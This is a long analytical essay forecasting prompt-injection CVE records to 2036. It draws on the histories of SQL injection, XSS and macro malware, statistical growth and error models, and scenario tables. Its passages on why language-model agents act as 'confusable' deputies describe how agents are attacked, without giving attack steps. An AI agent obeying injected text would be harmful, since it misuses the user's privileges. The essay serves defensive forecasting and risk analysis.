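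The history of macros resembles that of agents in several ways. A macro, like an injected instruction, arrives in an ordinary document and does damage with powers the user has already granted. For years the main protection was a prompt that people learned to click through, much as Claude Code's users accept nearly all of its permission prompts. Because vendors treated the behaviour as a feature, macro attacks barely showed up in CVE counts, even though they were one of the most common forms of attack on office workers.

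### Test whether prompt injection will follow the same path

The optimistic case is that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. Developers are adding language models to their products before most of them understand the risk, as they did with databases around 2000. SQL injection records first peaked ten years after the flaw was described, then fell as safer methods became the default. If prompt injection, named in 2022, took as long to peak, its records would peak in 2032 and decline over the last four years of the forecast.

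David C accepts the first half of that story and expects a wave of breaches like the one that followed SQL injection if developers embed models in most applications without designing for the risk. He doubts the second half because language models don't distinguish between data and instructions. The systems affected by SQL injection, XSS and buffer overflows do, so engineers can enforce the distinction. Some ARM processors, for example, tag areas of memory so that the hardware can catch improper access.

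David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", the standard term for a program that someone less privileged tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose behalf it is acting on. He calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it has no dependable way to make that check. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent of parameterised queries.

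The history of SQL injection weakens both positions as predictions about record counts. Parameterised queries are about as complete as a fix can be, yet there were more than twice as many SQL injection records in 2024 as in 2006. The optimists therefore can't assume that a good fix would bring a lasting fall in records. But the lack of a complete fix also matters less to the count than David C's argument might suggest, because records keep accumulating either way. The difference he describes should mainly affect how safe a careful developer can make a product. A developer who uses parameterised queries everywhere can stop worrying about most SQL injection, but an equally careful maker of an email assistant can't yet do the same for prompt injection.

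XSS resembles prompt injection more closely than SQL injection does. In both, the remedy depends on context, filters miss unusual wording, and every new input is another chance to make a mistake. If prompt injection behaves like XSS, its vulnerability count won't peak before 2036, although its share may go up and down.

Macros are the best evidence that a class of vulnerability can decline even when the underlying flaw isn't fixed. Microsoft blocked macros in files from the internet, without making Office able to tell good macros from bad ones. David C recommends something similar for agents, which is that a model processing text from an outsider should have only the outsider's privileges. But most people can manage without macros from the internet, whereas an email assistant that can't act on incoming email loses much of its purpose. Office could also find and disable a macro while still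 showing the rest of the document, but injected text isn't a separate part that can be removed.

The strong declines followed changes to defaults in web frameworks, Android's new code and Office. Forecasters looking for early signs of a decline in prompt injection should therefore watch the default behaviour of the most popular agent frameworks. A new defence that developers have to choose and configure is weaker evidence, since parameterised queries were available for years before the number of recorded SQL injection flaws fell.

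### Include the classes that stayed small

These four classes are well known because they became large, so using them alone would make rapid growth look normal. MITRE's list of 37 types helps correct for this. Only six of the 37 (16%) reached 5% of all records in any year from 2001 to 2006, and only four (11%) reached 10%. The 16% and 11% figures are probably still too high, because MITRE left out types that appeared too rarely to track.

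Prompt injection still makes up a tiny share of CVE records by comparison. The 24 to 28 labelled records that probably belong in the strict count are about 0.025% of the roughly 106,000 published from January to November 2026. Even if the true count were ten times larger, the share would be about 0.25%. SQL injection had reached 1.8% in 2002, four years after it was described.

A low count of reported flaws may only mean that few people are looking. In 2006 MITRE called cross-site request forgery a "sleeping giant". In this attack, a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Five CVE records described the flaw that year, although specialists regularly found it in their clients' software. MITRE predicted a significant increase once more researchers took an interest. The count reached 420 in 2019, and the flaw ranked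 third in MITRE's 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses.

Average growth rates from the same counts give a sense of what is possible:

| Type | Period | Records per year | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP remote file inclusion | 2002–2006 | 7 to 913 | 238% |
| SQL injection | 2002–2006 | 38 to 944 | 123% |
| XSS | 2002–2006 | 187 to 1,282 | 62% |
| All CVE records | 2002–2006 | 2,138 to 6,944 | 34% |
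| Cross-site request forgery | 2006–2019 | 5 to 420 | 41% |
| Shell injection | 2006–2019 | 29 to 334 | 21% |
| All CVE records | 2006–2019 | 6,944 to 16,225 | 7% |

Records of PHP remote file inclusion, which makes a website load and run an attacker's code from elsewhere, rose from 96 to 913 in one year, probably because criminals were using it to take over web servers. The fast growth rates in the table for SQL injection and XSS lasted no more than a few years. A forecaster who projected SQL injection's 123% annual growth forward from 2006 would have predicted about 32 million records for 2019, when there were actually 446.

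### Choose base rates for the forecast

At the end of 2036, 14 years will have passed since prompt injection was named. SQL injection reached that age in 2012, when its count was well below its peak. Macro malware reached it in 2009, during a quiet period, and XSS in 2014, when its count was steady but its share of all CVE records had fallen. None of the three was growing quickly at that age, though SQL injection and macro malware both came back later. The annual total of CVE records also grew slowly, from 6,944 in 2006 to 8,786 in 2015, which held down the count of every class. Because the total is now growing much faster, a forecaster should use these histories to forecast prompt injection's share of records, and forecast the total separately.

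Common types of software flaw tend to stay common. MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) found that 15 weaknesses appeared in all five Top 25 lists from 2019 to 2023. If prompt injection enters the Top 25, a forecaster should expect it to remain there for several years unless the CWE labels change.

In the table below, the remaining share compares the latest share with the highest one from 2001 to 2006, and the remaining count compares the latest count with the 2006 count. The Android row starts from 2019 and the macro row from October 2021. The range for SQL injection is wide because its share halved at some time between 2009 and 2019, probably early in that period. With so few cases, these figures are better for setting the width of a forecast's range than its central value.

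| Class | First described | Usable fix | Years from description to peak count | Years from fix to halved share | Remaining level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 1998 | 2004 (PHP) | 10 to the first peak; probably higher again in 2024 | 5–15 | 40% of the share, 2.2 times the count (2024) |
| XSS | 2000 | About 2008–2010 (escaping by default) | More than 20 | No lasting halving by 2024 | 86% of the share, 4.9 times the count (2024) |
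| Memory errors, all software | 1972 | 2015 (Rust) | More than 40 | Not halved by 2019 | 81% of the share, 5.5 times the count (2019) |
| Memory errors, Android only | – | About 2019 (safer languages for new code) | – | About 3 | About a quarter of the share (2025), less than a quarter of the count (2024) |
| Office macro malware | 1995 | 2022 (blocked by default) | No CVE series | Under 1, measured by attachments | About a third of the attachments (June 2022) |

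## Choose a growth model and set its error from past forecasts

The histories of older flaws suggest how fast a class of vulnerabilities can grow and how long it may take to peak. To turn that into yearly counts, a forecaster needs a curve for the expected number and a range around it for the actual number. Prompt injection has only a few dozen labelled records, and almost any curve can fit that few, so the errors of earlier forecasts are a better guide to the width of the range than how well a curve fits.

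### Start with exponential growth

The exponential model assumes the same percentage growth every year:

$$y(t) = y_0\,(1+g)^t$$

where $y_0$ is the count in the starting year, $g$ the yearly growth rate and $t$ the number of years since then. It often describes the first few years of a new class well, but any error in $g$ compounds.

Suppose a vulnerability class has 12 records in its first year and 24 in its second. Counts this small vary a lot by chance. If the records are random, independent events, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about $\sqrt{1/12 + 1/24} \approx 0.35$, and the 90% range for the yearly growth factor runs from about 1.1 to 3.6. Over ten years, growth at the bottom of that range multiplies the count by three, and growth at the top multiplies it by more than 300,000. The higher figure is implausible, but the reason for rejecting it comes from outside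 the data, and it is better to build that outside knowledge into the forecast explicitly.

### Don't fit a ceiling to early data

The logistic curve starts like an exponential and then levels off. Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya applied it to the discovery of vulnerabilities in a single program. Let $\Omega$ be the number found so far and $B$ the number that people will eventually find. The model assumes that the rate of discovery depends on both the number found and the number left:

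$$\frac{d\Omega}{dt} = A\,\Omega\,(B-\Omega), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Omega(t) = \frac{B}{BC\,e^{-ABt}+1}$$

Here $A$ sets the speed and $C$ the starting point. Discovery is slow while researchers learn the program, speeds up as more of them study it, and slows again when few flaws remain.

*A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) tested this model and seven others on 30 releases of four web browsers. A straight line predicted best during a release's first 12 months, and the logistic curve did from month 13 to month 36. For Firefox 3.0, the logistic curve fitted at month 30 has a ceiling of 183 vulnerabilities and reaches half of that around month 15. It makes sense that the logistic curve predicted better later, because a ceiling is hard to estimate until growth slows.

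The formula shows why. While $\Omega$ is much smaller than $B$, the term $B - \Omega$ is almost equal to $B$, and the model reduces to exponential growth at the rate $AB$. Early data can pin down the product $AB$ but not $B$ itself. The invented yearly counts below all start at 10 and initially double every year:

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
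| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 39 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 75 | 79 | 80 |
| 10 | 912 | 5,062 | 10,240 |

The three curves differ by at most five records in year 3, while chance alone would move a count of 80 by about nine. By year 10, the highest curve is 11 times the lowest.

Software will still fit a ceiling when the data barely constrain it, but the result may depend more on the starting guess than on the data. The code published with *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025) starts its search for the ceiling at 1.5 times the largest count so far, which is a sensible guess.

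The Alhazmi–Malaiya model also assumes a fixed number of flaws, but every new agent or connector adds flaws to a class such as prompt injection. The assumption can fail even for a single product. Nguyen and Massacci note that a new version of Firefox could differ from the previous one in 30% or more of its code, and that merging the versions' vulnerability data produced a trend that no single version had.

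A ceiling is easier to defend for a class's share of all CVE records. Cross-site scripting and buffer overflows each reached about a fifth of all records, while other classes stayed small. A forecaster could draw the ceiling for prompt injection from the range of these past shares, and would then need the few available prompt-injection records only to estimate the current level.

### Allow for more scatter than a Poisson count

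Each of these curves gives an expected count $\mu$. The simplest model of the scatter around $\mu$ is the Poisson distribution, in which records appear independently and the variance equals the mean. If $\mu$ is 30, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5.

CVE records don't appear independently, because one CNA can publish a dozen in a day. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with an extra parameter, $\alpha$:

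$$\text{variance} = \mu + \alpha\mu^2$$

With $\mu = 30$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the variance is 30 + 90 = 120 and the standard deviation is about 11, twice the Poisson figure. The spread in Gamblin's weekly totals for early 2026 is about ten times what a Poisson model implies, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.1.

That value doesn't necessarily apply to yearly counts. If busy and quiet weeks came at random, they would mostly cancel out over a year, and the yearly $\alpha$ would be only about a fiftieth as large. The variation would remain if a CNA stayed unusually active all year. A small class that depends heavily on one publisher, as prompt injection depends on VulnCheck, could easily have a yearly $\alpha$ above 0.1. Estimating the yearly $\alpha$ directly would take many years of counts.

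The best direct comparison of these models on sparse security data comes from Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Borrowing Strength Across Vulnerabilities*. They forecast "sightings", which are public signs that people are discussing or exploiting a particular flaw, for the next seven days. The error score is in sightings per day, and lower is better:

| Model | Error score |
|---|---|
| Average of the last seven days | 0.27 |
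| Negative binomial, constant rate | 0.38 |
| Poisson, constant rate | 0.58 |
| Negative binomial with a fitted time trend | 4.53 |

The trend model did so badly because it extended short bursts of activity exponentially. Sightings flare up and fade within weeks, so yearly CVE counts may still have a trend, but the result shows that fitting a trend to scarce data can make forecasts much worse. More elaborate time-series methods don't solve this problem. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) write that the common ARIMA family needs 50 to 100 observations, and the CWE-1427 label has existed for only about 24 months.

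### Borrow part of the growth rate from other classes

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy got their largest improvement from pooling, which pulls the estimate for one flaw towards the average of many others, more strongly when that flaw has less data. With five days of history, pooling cut the error by about 25% compared with the same model fitted to each flaw alone. The result was similar when they repeated the test on 200 flaws.

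The same idea works for growth rates. The class that went from 12 records to 24 grew by a factor of 2. Suppose comparable classes grow by 40% a year on average, a factor of 1.4. If the spread in their growth rates is about as large as the chance error in this class's rate, the best estimate is halfway between the two factors on a logarithmic scale. That is $\sqrt{2 \times 1.4} \approx 1.67$, or growth of 67% a year. After another year or two of records, the class's own growth would count for more.

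For a few dozen noisy records, a reasonable choice is an exponential growth curve with negative binomial variation in the counts around it. The growth rate should come partly from other vulnerability classes, and growth should slow as this class's share of all CVE records approaches a ceiling taken from past cases. A straight line or a recent average is good enough to forecast the next year.

### Expect the trend to break

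None of these curves allows for a sudden change in how many flaws people find or record. Empirical Security's segmented model lets the growth rate change at a month $\tau$. A forecaster can also add the term $d\,\mathbf{1}[t \ge \tau]$ to the model's formula for the log of the expected count. This term is 0 before month $\tau$ and $d$ from then on, so it shifts the level once without changing the growth rate. The two kinds of break can look alike for a year or two. After ten years, a one-off jump of 50% leaves the count at 1.5 times what it would have been otherwise, while a rise in yearly growth from 10% to 20% leaves it at 2.4 times.

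The best-known break in the CVE series came in 2017. The yearly total grew slowly until 2015, then nearly doubled by 2019. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury, 2020) describes step changes around 2005 and 2017 and a smaller one in 2014, and mentions a push in 2017 to publish old vulnerabilities. CSO Online's *CISOs must separate signal from noise as CVE volume soars* (2026) describes the 2017 break as the point when totals began to rise more steeply, which would be a change in the growth rate. The series may have had both a step change and a change in growth rate that year.

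The change that Empirical Security found in October 2022 and the surge of 2026 bring the total to five breaks in about 25 years. At that rate, a decade would contain two breaks on average, and the chance of none would be about 14% ($e^{-2}$). The list is rough because people identified the breaks afterwards and by different methods. Still, a ten-year forecast that extends one smooth curve assumes there will be no breaks, which is unlikely. Two years of prompt-injection records are not enough to locate a break within that class, so the forecaster has to widen the range to allow for future breaks.

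### Follow FIRST's forecasts to their results

FIRST, the association of incident-response teams, has the best public record of forecasting CVE totals. Its forecasting team, led by Éireann Leverett, uses a method developed from the 2020 paper, which reports errors within 3% on average for forecasts a year ahead. The test consisted of 72 forecasts, one for every tenth day between September 2018 and September 2020. But each covered a full year, so neighbouring forecasts shared almost all of their data, and the whole test contained only about three separate years. None of those years included a break as large as the one in 2017.

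Forecasting one year ahead is also easier because CNAs have already reserved numbers for some of the records. Leverett and colleagues found a median wait of 51 days between reservation and publication. One of their models therefore estimates the number of publications in a period as

$$E = (Q + \lambda) \times P(W \le w)$$

where $Q$ is the number of reserved but unpublished records, $\lambda$ the number of new reservations expected in the period, and $P(W \le w)$ the chance that a record's wait $W$ is no longer than the period $w$. The queue says almost nothing about 2036. It can't help much with a single class either, because a reserved number has no public description.

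FIRST (2025) forecast 45,505 records for 2025, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000, and later reported an error of 7.48%. In Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), Leverett gave the final total as 49,972, just inside that range.

FIRST then changed its model. In February 2026, FIRST (2026) published a median forecast of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, and cited the 7.48% error as evidence that its methodology was reliable. That error almost certainly came from the old model, since the 2025 forecast had a much narrower range and Leverett described the method with asymmetric intervals as new. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) attributed the error to the new method.

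KIberblick reports two totals for mid-November 2026, VulnCheck's 100,222 on 13 November and the tracker CVE.ICU's 97,664 the next morning. Extending the average daily pace to the end of the year gives roughly 114,000, just inside FIRST's interval.

That is probably too low, because records were appearing much faster in the autumn than in the spring. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, lists 57,883 records for the first eight months. Epoch AI's count through November is about 106,000, so September to November averaged about 16,000 a month. At that rate, December would bring the year's total to about 122,000, slightly above the top of the interval. The total would stay inside the interval only if December had fewer than about 11,700 records.

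| Forecast | Central figure | Range | Result | Error of central figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 2025, made in early 2025 | 45,505 | 41,000–50,000 | About 49,200 | 7.5% |
| For 2026, made in February 2026 | 59,427 | 30,012–117,673 | About 122,000 (projected) | 51% |
| For 2026, made in June 2026 | About 66,000 | – | About 122,000 (projected) | 46% |

The June update hardly helped because it extended data that ended in April, just before the surge. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) notes that the actual total passed the updated forecast in September. Gamblin's analysis behind the update used exponential smoothing, which gives recent counts the most weight and projects them forward. It predicted about 17,100 records for September to November, but about 48,000 appeared.

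Gamblin expected AI-assisted auditing to become important in the second half of 2026, but the model could not account for this, and most of the caveats on its numbers explained why the total might be lower. A forecaster who foresees a possible break in the trend should include it in the forecast range as well as the commentary.

### Reconcile the two February figures

Gamblin's page gives FIRST's February forecast as 43,757, the sum of twelve monthly forecasts, rather than the yearly median of 59,427. FIRST's public code, which ecosyste.ms' *vuln4cast* catalogues, has separate models for quarters and for years, so the monthly figures probably came from a different model than the yearly median, and the two models need not agree. Even within one model, monthly medians needn't add up to the yearly median, because a few very busy months can raise the total without changing the typical month.

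The measured error of a forecast depends heavily on the baseline. The 20,293 records published by the end of April were 46% above the monthly forecasts but only about 4% above the pace needed to reach the median forecast of 59,427 for the year. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports the 46% overshoot and the median together. A reader who applied that 46% to the median would expect about 87,000 records for the year, which nobody had forecast.

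FIRST's medians of 51,018 for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028 are both below its 2026 median, and they look even stranger after the surge because they are less than half the likely 2026 total. The press release calls this "continued growth", although the median falls 14% from 2026 to 2027. Reaching the 2027 median would now take a drop of about 58% in one year. Some fall is possible, since CVE totals can drop sharply, as they did in 2003, and some of the 2026 records come from backlogs that will run out. A new forecast should start from the 2026 total and treat a partial fall as one possible outcome.

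### Set the width of the interval

If FIRST had kept the 2025 range of about 10% either way, its 2026 range would have been roughly 53,500 to 65,300, and the likely total would be nearly twice the upper limit. The small error in 2025 was a poor guide to 2026 because no large break occurred in 2025. FIRST was right to widen the interval, even though the wider interval may still be slightly too narrow.

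FIRST calls the new interval asymmetric, which is true in absolute numbers. In ratios it is symmetric, because the upper limit is 1.98 times the median and the median is 1.98 times the lower limit. This suggests a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve. In a bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

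$$s = \frac{\ln 1.98}{1.645} \approx 0.415$$

Under that distribution, the total has about a two-in-three chance of exceeding 50,000, though the press release said flatly that 2026 would be the first year above that number. The chance of exceeding the upper limit is 5%, half the 10% that Leverett mentioned to Computer Weekly.

For longer forecasts, a simple assumption is that each year brings a new, independent surprise of the same size. The variances then add up, and after $h$ years the 90% interval runs from the median divided by a factor $k$ to the median multiplied by it, where

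$$k = e^{1.645\,s\sqrt{h}}$$

The two February forecasts provide a rough check on $s$. Their errors on the logarithmic scale are about 0.08 for 2025 and 0.72 for 2026, with a root mean square of 0.5. Two errors are too few to establish a value for $s$, but they suggest that 0.415 isn't too large.

| Years ahead | Factor with s = 0.415 | Factor with s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
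| 5 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 13.5 |

FIRST's upper bound for 2028, nearly 193,000, is 3.6 times its median, a ratio between the two factors for three years ahead. By this rule, the 90% interval for all CVE records in 2036 should extend at least about ninefold in each direction. That interval would be too wide if surges usually reverse, and too narrow if breaks tend to change the growth rate. The interval for prompt injection needs to be wider because its share of the total is also uncertain. If the errors in the total and the share are independent, their variances add on the logarithmic scale.

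These factors describe prediction intervals, which cover the actual count. A confidence interval, in the strict sense, covers only the uncertainty about the average and is always narrower. Forecasters, including FIRST, often call prediction intervals "confidence intervals", so anyone judging a forecast should check which one it gives.

### Score the central figure and the interval

Percentage error is the usual score for a central figure:

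$$\text{error} = \frac{|\text{actual} - \text{forecast}|}{\text{actual}}$$

The measured forecast error depends on which count of 2025 CVEs is used. FIRST's error of 7.48% implies a total of about 49,180, which matches the "more than 49,100" in Quinn (2026), *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers*. The error is 8.9% with Leverett's count of 49,972 and 5.5% with CVE.ICU's 48,150. The forecaster should name the source of the count before the year starts.

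The percentage error also depends on the denominator. Gamblin gives both 46.3% and 30.6% for the same four months of 2026. The larger figure is the total excess as a percentage of the forecast, and the smaller is the average of the monthly errors, each as a percentage of the actual count. Dividing by the actual count limits the error to 100% when a forecast is too low but sets no limit when it is too high.

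Percentage error works badly for classes with few records. If the forecast is three records and one appears, the error is 200%, and if none appear it is undefined. Leverett and colleagues prefer to square the difference between $\ln(\text{actual}+1)$ and $\ln(\text{forecast}+1)$. This measure is defined at zero, and a miss of 100 adds little to it when the count is 1,000.

The basic score for intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A 90% interval should miss about one time in ten, so a single miss in 2026 wouldn't prove that FIRST's interval was badly made. Judging that takes many forecasts. Over ten forecasts, a forecaster whose intervals contain 90% of outcomes in the long run has a 74% chance of getting at least nine right, but one whose intervals contain only 70% still has a 15% chance. Coverage can also be too high, because a wide enough interval will contain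 any outcome. In one of Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's tests, intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained about 96%, so they were wider than necessary.

### Score the whole distribution

The log score prevents that trick. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so higher scores (closer to zero) are better. Forecasters score badly if they spread probability over a billion outcomes, because each outcome gets very little, or if they are overconfident and then surprised. On average, they get their best score by stating the probabilities they believe.

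For example, two forecasts of next year's strict count could both have a mean of 30, one using a Poisson distribution and the other a negative binomial with $\alpha$ = 0.1.

| Actual count | Poisson probability | Poisson log score | Negative binomial probability | Negative binomial log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3% | −2.6 | 3.6% | −3.3 |
| 45 | 0.23% | −6.1 | 1.2% | −4.4 |
| 60 | 0.00005% | −14.6 | 0.17% | −6.4 |

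If exactly 30 records appear, the narrow Poisson forecast scores 0.7 better. If the count is double the expected number, as the 2026 total probably will be, it scores 8.2 worse. Offsetting that one miss would take about a dozen years in which the central forecast was exactly right.

Some forecasters find this penalty too severe, especially when a model gives an outcome a probability near zero only because of a technical detail. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy instead use the continuous ranked probability score, the error score in their results above. It is the average distance between the simulated outcomes and the actual one, minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated outcomes. A near miss therefore raises the score less than a wide miss, and the score is in the same units as the count.

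Whichever score a forecaster uses, it needs a simple baseline for comparison, such as predicting that next year's total will equal this year's. That baseline would have had an error of about 17% for 2025, compared with 7.5% for FIRST's forecast. For 2026, its error would be about 61%, compared with 51% for FIRST's February median. FIRST did better in both years, but in 2026, the year of the break, its advantage was small compared with its error.

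## Work the forecast through to 2036

The earlier estimates of agent growth, defences, searching and recording fit into one formula:

$$R = N \times f \times d \times q$$

Here $R$ is the number of new records in a year, $N$ the number of agent products in real use, $f$ the average number of unrecorded flaws per product, $d$ the share of those flaws that someone finds, and $q$ the share of found flaws that are recorded under the chosen label. In the earlier chain from flaw to record, $F$ stood for $N \times f$, and $q$ covered both reporting and publication.

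Nobody can estimate the absolute values of the inputs with any confidence. Padilla's audit works out at 0.16 reportable flaws per server, while Zha and colleagues confirmed 1.24 per server. Forecasts based on those two densities would differ by a factor of 7.5 even if the other three inputs were identical. It is safer to start from last year's count and estimate how much each input will change, because the unknown levels then cancel out.

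### Work through one year

Suppose the label now yields 30 genuine records a year, and take these invented growth factors for the next year:

| Input | Growth factor | Log standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent products | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Flaws per product | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Share found | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Share recorded under the label | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The factors multiply because each one scales the result of the others. If there are 1.6 times as many products and each has 0.9 times as many flaws, there are 1.44 times as many flaws to find. All four factors together give 1.6 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.2 ≈ 2.6 times as many records, or about 78.

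The last column gives the uncertainty of each factor as a ratio. A log standard deviation of 0.4 means a 90% chance that the true factor lies within 1.9 times the estimate in either direction ($e^{1.645 \times 0.4} \approx 1.9$). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add when the quantities do. The combined standard deviation is therefore

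$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^2} = \sqrt{0.45} \approx 0.67$$

and the 90% range runs from 2.6 divided by $e^{1.645 \times 0.67} \approx 3.0$ to 2.6 multiplied by it. That is 0.9 to 7.8 times, or 26 to 234 records. Even with fairly modest doubts about each input, the forecaster can't rule out a small fall.

The inputs are probably not independent, because a boom in agents brings more products and attracts more researchers. With a correlation of 0.5 between those two factors, the range widens to about 0.8 to 8.6 times.

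CIRCL's page and the two OpenHuman records together show eight to ten strict records under the label between 20 October and 3 December 2026. A full year at that pace would produce 65 to 80, so the central forecast of 78 could be reached without any growth beyond the autumn's pace. But the sample is small, and VulnCheck published four of the records, so the autumn may have been a burst.

### Replace the invented inputs

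The forecast question covers prompt injections under any label, including records like EchoLeak's. Nobody has measured how many lack the CWE-1427 label, so this forecast assumes that about half have it and starts the strict count at 60 for 2026. The true count could easily be anywhere from 30 to 120. $q$ no longer includes wider use of the label, because that would raise the labelled count without changing the strict one.

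Growth in products is the easiest input to get badly wrong. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers in the official MCP registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August. At that rate, the registry would grow 34-fold in a year. Afsar warns that two snapshots don't establish a trend, and some of the rise may come from people listing servers that already existed. Padilla's pool of candidate servers also grew 18% in six days in July. Padilla thought this was mostly because the directories were still catching up.

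Many listed servers also don't work. Afsar drew 400 locally run servers at random and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Only 48.8% responded properly, 37.5% failed to start, and most of the rest needed credentials. Directories also list different servers. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) gathered more than 10,000 servers, but only 862 appeared in all three directories it compared.

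Download figures would help to exclude unused products, though they are somewhat biased towards programmers' tools. Stein found that IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of uses on Smithery, a directory that records use. If listed servers tripled in 2027, the earlier scaling range for connectors would give 1.4 to 3 times as many records. A factor of 1.6 is towards the cautious end of that range.

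The figure of 0.9 for flaws per product remains an assumption because the available scans don't form a series over time. Better models should reduce new records only slightly at first, and many new connectors are built with little care. In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of tools lacked the optional notes that an agent can use to check whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it.

The best evidence is on the share of vulnerabilities that are found. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted vulnerability research, found that CVE records surged unevenly in 2026. Between the first ten months of 2025 and the same period in 2026, records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose 1.6-fold. Records that named an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290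 in the first ten months of 2026, though most records name no tool.

Small agent projects rarely have the big vendors' search tools, so the third-party figure fits them better. That figure includes some growth in the amount of software and in recording, so the share of vulnerabilities found would grow by a factor of less than 1.6. However, researchers are turning towards agents, and searching is getting easier for newcomers, which would both raise the share. Lbath and colleagues found that 70% of finder credits in 2026 went to people or teams with no earlier credit. A factor of 1.5 seems reasonable for the growth in the share found.

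| Input for 2027 | Growth factor | Log standard deviation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level (60 records) | – | 0.4 | Labelled records, doubled by assumption |
| Agent products | 1.6 | 0.3 | Registry and download data, heavily discounted |
| Flaws per product | 0.9 | 0.3 | Assumption |
| Share found | 1.5 | 0.4 | Growth in third-party CVE records |
| Share recorded | 1.1 | 0.3 | Assumption |

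The factors multiply to about 2.4, which gives 143 strict records in 2027. If the negative binomial $\alpha$ is 0.1, yearly scatter in CVE counts adds a log standard deviation of about 0.33. The total log standard deviation is then 0.84, and the 90% range is about 36 to 560.

### Why the yearly rate can't continue

If the number of records multiplied by 2.6 every year, 30 records would become more than 400,000 after ten years, over three times the likely total of all CVE records for 2026. None of the four factors looks absurd for a single year, but two of them are shares and can't exceed 100%.

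If people now find a fifth of the flaws and record 30% of those they find, the share found can grow at most fivefold and the share recorded at most 3.3-fold. Growing 1.5 times a year, the share found would reach its limit in four years. Together, the two shares can multiply the count by no more than 17, whereas ten years of compounding without these limits would multiply it by 357. Applying the limits cuts the forecast from 400,000 to about 19,000, which still assumes 110 times as many products.

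Easily found flaws may also run out. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software and another that found flaws declining in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. Their own data up to October 2026 show no sign of depletion. Depletion should matter less for agents because their code changes quickly.

The square-root rule for widening an interval assumes that yearly errors are independent. If a forecaster has the growth rate wrong, the same error repeats every year, and uncertainty on the log scale grows in proportion to time. A ten-year forecast therefore needs separate accounts of how growth might slow, and the three paths below provide them.

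### Build three paths

**A fix spreads.** Someone develops a reliable design for keeping untrusted text away from risky actions, and the main agent frameworks make it the default around 2030. Hosted assistants could adopt it quickly. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision (2026)* describes how large operators adopted QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, almost at once, while people who ran their own servers took years. Agent connectors also include many neglected products. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 MCP servers for 89 days, in which the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. The neglected products would keep adding vulnerability records long after the popular ones were safe.

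**Defences keep improving.** Models resist more attacks, and vendors add checks and close the worst routes, but these measures don't provide a general fix. The number of flaws per product falls steadily while the number of products multiplies. Prompt-injection CVE records increase quickly until about 2030, then grow about as fast as CVE records in general, so their share levels off.

**Adoption grows faster than defences improve.** Companies put agents into most kinds of software, and amateurs publish far more of them. Each product remains nearly as flawed as today's, and automated searches for vulnerabilities are cheap enough to cover even obscure products.

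The table gives the growth of each input since 2026. The strict count is 60 times the product of the growth figures in a row. Apart from the 2027 figures already discussed, all of these numbers are assumptions.

| Path and year | Products | Flaws per product | Share found | Share recorded | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix spreads, 2027 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 140 |
| Fix spreads, 2030 | 5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 360 |
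| Fix spreads, 2036 | 10 | 0.08 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 170 |
| Defences hold, 2027 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 140 |
| Defences hold, 2030 | 5 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 630 |
| Defences hold, 2036 | 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 870 |
| Adoption outruns, 2027 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 190 |
| Adoption outruns, 2030 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.2 | 1,700 |
| Adoption outruns, 2036 | 25 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.4 | 6,700 |

Even if a fix spreads and removes 92% of the flaws in each product, the forecast has nearly three times as many records in 2036 as in 2026, because there are ten times as many products and much more searching for flaws. Recorded SQL injection flaws also increased despite a good remedy.

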